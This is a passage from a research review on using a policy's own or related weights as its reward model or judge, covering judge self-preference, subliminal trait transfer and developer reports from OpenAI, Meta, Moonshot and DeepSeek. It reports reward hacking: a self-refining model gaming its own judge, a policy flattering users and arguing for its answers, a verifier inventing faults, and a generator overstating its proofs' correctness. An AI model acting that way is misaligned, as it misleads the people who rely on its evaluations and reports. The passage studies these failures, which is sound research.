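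The same difference appeared in the language models before anyone had turned them into reward models. Christian and colleagues scored each possible answer by

½(p + q)·(log q − log p)

where p is its probability under a Gemma model and q its probability under a Llama model. The weight in front keeps words that neither model would ever use from dominating the result. In all 21 pairings of instruction-tuned Llama and Gemma models, "Freedom" scored higher than "Love". The word lists also revealed the difference in the original pretrained models.

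They then trained their own reward models from a 3-billion-parameter Llama and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma, with identical data and settings. In a run on 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between the two was widest at the start, narrowed for about a third of the run, and then persisted. In separate runs with different amounts of data, training on about 100,000 pairs removed most of the difference. A reward model built from a third family, Qwen, still differed from both after 100,000 pairs. Another group's Llama and Gemma reward models differed after more than 630,000 pairs, but that group used a training method designed to preserve the original model's language abilities, which may have preserved its leanings too.

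If a policy comes from the same base model as its reward model, such a leaning can count twice. Training with a drift penalty ideally produces a policy whose probability for each answer is proportional to

π_base(y)·exp(β·r(y))

where π_base is the starting policy and β sets how strongly the reward counts. Suppose the starting policy answers "Freedom" twice as often as "Love", and the reward model's inherited preference is worth another factor of two. The trained policy would then answer "Freedom" four times as often. With a reward model that leans equally far the other way, the two preferences would cancel. This is an inference from the formula, since Christian and colleagues trained no policies. A different base model can also make a worse teacher for other reasons, as the *RewardBench 2* runs suggest. Their evidence also concerns very short answers, where a base model's favourite words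 may matter more than they would in a page of code.

### Why judges prefer their own answers

When the policy and the judge have identical weights, the judge grades its own work. Early experiments found that language models rated their own answers above other models' answers, which researchers called *self-preference*. But a good model should often prefer its own answers, because they are often better. An experiment needs an independent way to tell which answer is right in order to separate justified preference from bias.

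In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) had eleven judges compare their own answers with those of seven other models. The questions were mathematics problems, factual multiple-choice questions and programming tasks, all of which have checkable answers. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, to cancel any preference for the first or second position.

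Models that solved more problems preferred their own answers more often and judged more accurately. When only one of the two answers was correct and Qwen2.5-72B chose its own on the mathematics test, it was right 96.6% of the time. This supports the argument that strong models favour themselves because they are better. But when its own answer was wrong and the other model's was right, Qwen2.5-72B still chose its own 86% of the time on mathematics and 73% on factual questions. Stronger models gave fewer wrong answers but were generally more likely to choose them over correct ones.

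Those figures still don't show that authorship matters. A model that gets a problem wrong may not understand it well enough to recognise any correct solution. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with a wrong answer to the same question from another model. The effect of authorship is then

Δs = s(own wrong answer) − s(another model's wrong answer)

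where s is the probability that the judge picks the wrong answer over a better one. (For tasks without checkable answers, other language models decided which answer was better.) The results varied widely:

| Judge and task | Picks its own wrong answer | Picks another model's wrong answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, mathematics | 54.1% | 34.1% | +20.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, factual questions | 65.4% | 42.1% | +23.3 |
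| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 32.9% | 37.6% | −4.7 |
| GPT-4, news summaries | 49.2% | 67.0% | −17.8 |

Across 37,448 comparisons, Roytburg and colleagues attribute 89.6% of the measured self-preference to the judge's general difficulty with the question, leaving 10.4% for authorship. Some individual figures are rough, such as the Qwen result in the table, which comes from only 20 problems. The remaining effect was larger on some open-ended tasks. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) had studied such tasks, using a panel of other language models to decide which answer was better. When Roytburg and colleagues applied their control to its data, the measured preference fell by 79% for following instructions and 68% for truthfulness, compared with 99% on the mathematics test.

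The 89.6% shows that most of the preference has nothing to do with a model recognising its own writing, but that isn't reassuring for a developer choosing an evaluator, because a policy gets the same reward for a wrong answer whatever the reason. If Qwen2.5-72B grades its own mathematics, the relevant figure is 54.1%. Switching to a policy whose errors resemble the other models' might reduce that to about 34%, which is still a lot of wrong answers.

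Chen and colleagues found that judges defended their mistakes less often when they reasoned at length before giving a verdict. Roytburg and colleagues got less consistent results after adding their control, and some Qwen models showed more self-preference with reasoning than without it. The benefit may depend on whether the reasoning exposes the original mistake or repeats it.

Unlike these experiments, *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024) let the writing model improve its answer in response to the judge. One language model wrote and judged essays under two different prompts, then revised each essay using its own feedback. Human annotators scored the essays by the same criteria, and the experimenters counted a significant divergence between the model's scores and the human scores as reward hacking. Reward hacking arose even though the experiment did not change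 the model's weights.

### Traits that pass through scores

A related model may also pass on preferences that nobody could detect by reading its output. Cloud and colleagues called this *subliminal learning* in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes their experiments, in which a teacher model instructed to be obsessed with cats continued sequences of numbers. A student model trained only on those numbers sometimes began to name cats as its favourite animal.

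Cloud and colleagues linked the effect to a teacher and student that started from the same weights. Later results make it doubtful that this condition is strict, so an evaluator from an unrelated lineage may not completely block such transfer. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports transfer between pretrained models with different initial weights, training text, sizes and even architectures. It also reports transfer when training changed all of the student's weights, which counts against the idea that the effect comes from LoRA, a method that trains only small added matrices.

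In all these experiments the student imitated a teacher's outputs. A policy in reinforcement learning writes its own text and gets only a score, so researchers could only infer that the result extended to evaluators until *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026) tested it. The students, a Llama model with about 1 billion parameters and a Qwen model with 1.7 billion, wrote lists of numbers or invented syllables. The judge was a copy of the student's starting model, given a preference for one animal through an instruction or fine-tuning. The reward for each list was the log-probability the judge gave it, and GRPO compared eight lists at a time. Each run had a matching run with a judge that preferred a different animal.

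The feedback formula from the theory of shared weights explains how a preference for elephants could travel this way. Let B be the student's log-probability for "elephant" minus its log-probability for "tiger" on questions about animals. For a small step of size η, training on the lists c changes B by about

ΔB ≈ η·Σ A(c)·k(c), where k(c) = ∇B·∇log π(c)

Here A(c) is the advantage of list c. Suppose two lists have k values of 3 and −3. If the elephant judge gives them advantages of 0.1 and −0.1, B rises by 0.6η. A tiger judge with the opposite advantages lowers B by the same amount. If the judge's preference affects only lists with a k of zero, B doesn't change. To change B, the judge has to favour the particular lists that move this student.

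Kim and Choi tested 46 valid combinations of student, animals, type of list and type of judge. In 17, the student's preference moved towards the judge's animal by a statistically reliable amount after 80 steps, and one more was borderline. The shifts in these 18 cases were small, with the relative probability of the two animal names differing between the matched runs by about 2% to 18%. The animal the student named in its answers changed in only two combinations, and neither change was reliable after correction for the number of tests.

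To check the cause, Kim and Choi took two of the combinations and removed the part of the reward that differed between the two judges. The policies still moved just as far from their starting points, but the transfer disappeared.

Common origin clearly mattered. None of the 46 combinations with a judge from the other model family showed reliable transfer, and neither did any of 16 combinations with 8-billion-parameter judges, some of which belonged to the student's own family. The animal preference still affected these judges' scores, but on different lists, and the effects correlated at most 0.12 with those on the student's own judge. Imitation may work across more distant models because a full text contains far more information than one score, though these experiments did not compare the two directly.

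A judge that starts as a copy of the policy can therefore pass on preferences that an unrelated judge apparently can't, or can't as easily. Kim and Choi repeated the test with judges that preferred rude, harsh or persuasive answers, while the students still wrote only numbers and syllables. After 80 steps, transfer was reliable in six of twelve combinations. In four of them, the student moved towards the judge's preference. In the other two it moved away, because during training the lists the judge favoured had started to push the student in the opposite direction.

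## What developers report about released models

Companies that train large models have to choose an evaluator before researchers settle how much shared errors matter, and several have explained their choice in their models' technical reports. These reports are good evidence that a design worked well enough to release, and of what its developers believed. They are much weaker evidence about the effects of sharing, because hardly any company trains a second large model just to compare evaluators. Companies have released successful models with both separate and shared evaluators, so release alone doesn't favour either design.

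### From small reward models to matching ones

OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT models were versions of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that the policies had up to 175 billion parameters and that a single reward model with 6 billion scored them all. The largest policy was about 29 times the size of its evaluator.

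OpenAI had also tried reward models with 175 billion parameters. These could reach a lower loss on held-out comparisons, but their training was less stable, a particular problem because the critic for PPO started from the reward model's weights. PPO would also have needed much more compute with a reward model and critic of that size. In preliminary experiments, the 6-billion-parameter reward models led to equally strong policies.

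The reward model's starting checkpoint seemed to matter little. OpenAI built the final reward model from a GPT-3 model fine-tuned on public language tasks, mostly for historical reasons, and got similar results when it started from plain GPT-3 or from the supervised model. All of these checkpoints belonged to the GPT-3 family, so the comparison doesn't cover evaluators built from unrelated models.

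*Llama 2* (2023) describes two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety. Meta started both from checkpoints of the chat model so that they would share its knowledge. Meta argued that an "information mismatch" could otherwise lead a reward model to favour hallucinations (invented facts).

If a user asks when a small town's bridge opened and the reward model lacks that information, it can't distinguish the real year from an invented one and may reward the more confident answer. A reward model with more knowledge than the policy would avoid this problem. Meta's argument therefore supports using an evaluator with at least the policy's knowledge, and starting both models from the same checkpoint is only one way to provide it.

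InstructGPT is a weak test of the worry that an evaluator's concepts will fall behind its policy's. Its policies invented facts less often than GPT-3 did, even though their reward model was small. But OpenAI measured this on tasks such as summarising, where the prompt includes the source text and the reward model can compare the output against it. The policies had also received supervised training, which may explain the improvement.

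Meta cites no experiment for its argument, and it did not rely on the common starting point to keep the reward models current. It warns that the models' accuracy can degrade quickly without exposure to the policy's newer outputs. Annotators therefore supplied comparisons in weekly batches, more than 1.4 million in all, and Meta gathered new ones on the latest chat models before each round of tuning. The final helpfulness reward model still agreed with annotators on only 63.2% of held-out helpfulness pairs. Agreement was 80.7% when annotators considered one answer significantly better and 54.7% when they saw almost no difference.

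### Kimi K2 as its own judge

By 2025 some developers were using the policy itself as a judge. *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a model with about a trillion parameters from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. In mathematics and coding, its rewards come mostly from known answers and tests. For creative writing and other open-ended requests, the model evaluates its own outputs:

1. Before reinforcement learning, supervised training on public and in-house preference data gives the model a basic ability to judge.
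2. Acting as the policy, the model writes several answers to each request.
3. Acting as the judge, it compares the answers in pairs against a set of rubrics and ranks them.
4. The training algorithm favours answers that earn more than the average for the group.
5. Throughout the run, the policy's latest attempts at checkable tasks provide new training data for the judge.

Moonshot calls the judge a critic, but it is a generative judge, not a value function. It is also not entirely clear how much the policy and the judge share, because Moonshot describes a model that judges its own outputs but also refers to updating "the critic model", which could have its own copy of the weights for part of the run.

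The core rubrics cover clarity, conversational fluency and an objective tone, and Moonshot's data team wrote others for particular kinds of request. Two further rules, meant to stop reward hacking, say that an answer may not open with praise for the user or the question, and may not explain why it is a good answer. The second rule suggests that the policy had started trying to persuade the judge that its answers were good. People had to decide that both habits were faults.

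Moonshot's main claim about lag is that the updates in the fifth step keep the judge's standards "in lockstep with the policy's evolution". It also says that better judgment on checkable tasks carries over to subjective ones. The report describes the updates only in outline. A simple version would show the judge two functions written by the policy, one that passed its tests and one that failed, and reward the judge for preferring the first.

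Some of this skill probably carries over. A judge that learns to detect contradictions in a proof may also detect them in a travel plan. Because the training data come from the current policy, the judge is also trained on the policy's latest behavior, which old preference labels can't cover. If the judge has begun to misread a feature that matters in both kinds of task, a test result can correct the error.

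Test results can't determine the value of a feature that matters only in subjective tasks, such as deciding how blunt a comment on someone's poem should be. A cue that helps the judge on checkable tasks can also make it worse on others. Suppose 80% of the policy's confident answers to mathematics problems are right and 40% of its hesitant ones are. If their errors are independent, then when a confident answer is paired with a hesitant one and only one is right, it's the confident one about 86% of the time. A judge trained on such pairs will likely learn to prefer confidence. If a user then asks whether to leave a steady job, that preference rewards the policy for sounding surer than it should.

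Moonshot reports a similar side effect but attributes it to the rubrics, which discourage hedging and favour a single clear answer. As a result, the model may sometimes overstate its certainty.

There is little direct evidence on the transfer. In Lu and colleagues' URPO experiments, training a self-judging model on checkable problems improved its verdicts far less than training it on preference labels did. But that model practised solving the problems, whereas Kimi K2 also trains on judging the solutions, which may transfer better.

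On July 17, 2025, Kimi K2 ranked first among open models and fifth overall on the LMSYS Arena leaderboard, based on more than 3,000 blind votes by users. This is useful evidence about subjective quality because the votes didn't come from Kimi's own judge. But Moonshot published no comparison with a version of Kimi K2 trained by a separate judge, so it's unclear from the ranking whether self-judging helped. Moonshot also didn't use self-judging for everything, since it trained a dedicated judge to detect factual claims that lack support in the text the model was given.

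The next model kept this mixture and, according to *Kimi K2.5* (2026), extended generative judges from chat to agents that write code, search for information or produce documents and other artifacts. The judges use several alternative rubrics so that the policy can't adapt to just one. *Kimi K2.5* describes their criteria but doesn't specify whether they run on the policy's weights. For synthetic visual puzzles, the older Kimi K2 gives the feedback. Moonshot built K2.5 from a late checkpoint of K2's pretraining, so in this case the evaluator is closely related to the policy but is no longer being trained.

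### A verifier and a generator that take turns

DeepSeek, another Chinese company, has given a fuller account of an evaluator that changes along with its policy. For *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write mathematical proofs in ordinary prose. A correct final answer doesn't guarantee a valid proof, so they needed an evaluator that could check the argument. They also expected a fixed evaluator to become inadequate as the proof writer, or *generator*, improved.

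Their evaluator, the *verifier*, is a generative judge. It lists a proof's faults and scores the proof 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it has minor errors or gaps, and 0 if it has a fatal flaw. Mathematicians scored an initial set of proofs on the same scale. If the verifier used the required format, its reward was 1 − |s′ − s|, where s′ is its score and s is the mathematicians' score.

The verifier could earn this reward by giving a bad proof the right score while inventing the faults. Shao and colleagues therefore had experts grade the verifier's written analyses, trained a second judge on those grades, and multiplied the verifier's reward by the second judge's grade. On held-out proofs, the average grade for the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's scores stayed as accurate as before. However, the second judge also assigned these grades, so some of the rise may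 come from the verifier fitting its analyses to that judge.

The generator needed a correction too. When Shao and colleagues asked it to write a proof and assess it in one go, it tended to declare the proof correct even when the separate verifier easily found flaws. They therefore made the generator's reward depend on its self-assessment:

R = 0.76·s + 0.24·(1 − |s′ − s|)·m

Here s is the verifier's score for the proof, s′ is the score the generator gives itself, and m is the grade for its written self-assessment. With m = 1, the rewards are:

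| Verifier's score | Generator's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

The generator does best by writing a correct proof, but if it fails, it earns more by admitting the failure.

In each round of training, Shao and colleagues first train the verifier, then start the generator from the verifier's checkpoint. After the generator has trained, they use selected outputs to fine-tune one checkpoint that can both generate and verify, and the next round's verifier starts from it. The new verifier can therefore begin with distinctions that the generator learned in the previous round. It may still fall behind during a round, because the generator trains after it does.

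Each round also produces new labels. For each new proof, the verifier writes several independent analyses, and the second judge checks every analysis that reports a fault. If the judge confirms enough of the analyses with the lowest score, the proof gets that score. If the judge confirms none of the reported faults, the proof gets a 1. Shao and colleagues discard the remaining proofs or send them to experts. In the last two rounds, they replaced human labelling entirely with this procedure. They say quality checks found good agreement with experts, but give no figure.

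Repetition helps when the verifier finds a flaw only some of the time. If each independent attempt has a 20% chance of spotting a flaw, eight attempts catch it 83% of the time and sixteen catch it 97% of the time. But if the verifier lacks the concept needed to recognize the flaw, its chance is zero on every attempt. The faulty proof then gets a 1, and the next verifier trains on that label. The automatic labels can make the verifier more consistent and better at finding flaws it already catches sometimes, but they give it no reliable way to discover flaws that all its attempts miss.

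The final results suggest that the model could still perform well despite such blind spots. Shao and colleagues let the final generator search for proofs and check them itself, with 64 analyses per proof. Mathematicians graded the best proofs and accepted complete solutions to five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and eleven of the twelve from the 2024 Putnam competition. On problems it had not fully solved, the model usually identified the real faults in its own proofs. One set of weights can therefore write difficult proofs and judge them well, at least with many attempts per proof and on the 24 competition problems tested, six of which came from a Chinese olympiad. It is less clear whether the shared checkpoints helped, because the experiments don't include a verifier that got the same new labels but restarted from an old checkpoint each round.

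### DeepSeek-V4 and the end of the separate judge

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) uses the policy network itself as the judge for tasks that are hard to verify, in place of a reward model with a scoring head. The policy grades answers in text using rubrics, and reinforcement learning trains its grading along with its answering. Fixed rules and test cases still score tasks that are easy to verify. Because the judge and the policy are the same network, the judge always has the policy's current representation, though it can still give a distinction the wrong value.

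DeepSeek's stated reasons concern labels and reasoning more than lag. A conventional reward model needs a lot of human annotation. DeepSeek says its judge performs better with only a small, varied set of human labels because it can reason about new cases, and it calls the resulting scores "highly robust". Its account of the judge includes no supporting measurements and no comparison with a separate judge.

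The judge also affects the released model only indirectly. DeepSeek uses it to train specialist models for different domains. The final model is then trained by on-policy distillation, in which it generates text and is trained to match the specialists' token probabilities on that text. If a judge and a specialist share a blind spot, the final model can inherit the specialist's mistake, even though no judge scores the final model at that stage.

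To show that shared weights caused the gains, DeepSeek would have to train another specialist with the same rubrics and labels but a separate judge. Controlled experiments on much smaller models give mixed results. Lu and colleagues' shared model was a slightly better judge than their separate one, while Zhu and colleagues found that self-judging helped one model and badly damaged a smaller one. These results may not apply to the larger of DeepSeek's two V4 models, which has 1.6 trillion parameters. Its greater ability should make it a better judge, but the self-preference measurements suggest that strong models are especially likely to favor their own answers when those answers are wrong.

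Comparing successive releases doesn't show what the evaluator contributed, because too much else changes between versions. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports a score of 74.2% on Deep-SWE, a software-engineering benchmark, up from 54.4% for the earlier V4-Flash. Moonshot says that *Kimi K3* (2026) scales about 2.5 times as efficiently as Kimi K2, and credits a new architecture together with better training and data.

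A policy that judges itself may lose little by not using an outside judge. In *Grad2Reward* (2026), a policy with 1.5 billion parameters that judged itself did nearly as well on four benchmarks as policies trained with larger outside judges, including one with 30 billion parameters. The outside judges differed from the policy in size and training as well as in weights, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of sharing representations.

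DeepSeek's decision to train the judge's grading may matter as much as its decision to share the weights. Raychev and colleagues compared trained and off-the-shelf judges, using a policy and judges with 4 billion parameters each. When the judges gave verdicts without reasoning, the policy's peak rating was 961 with the trained judge and 476 with the off-the-shelf one. When the judges reasoned first, the trained judge again led to the higher peak, but its policy's rating then fell to a final 501, below the 542 reached with the off-the-shelf judge. All these judges had fixed weights, so at least the early benefit of training a judge doesn't depend on sharing.
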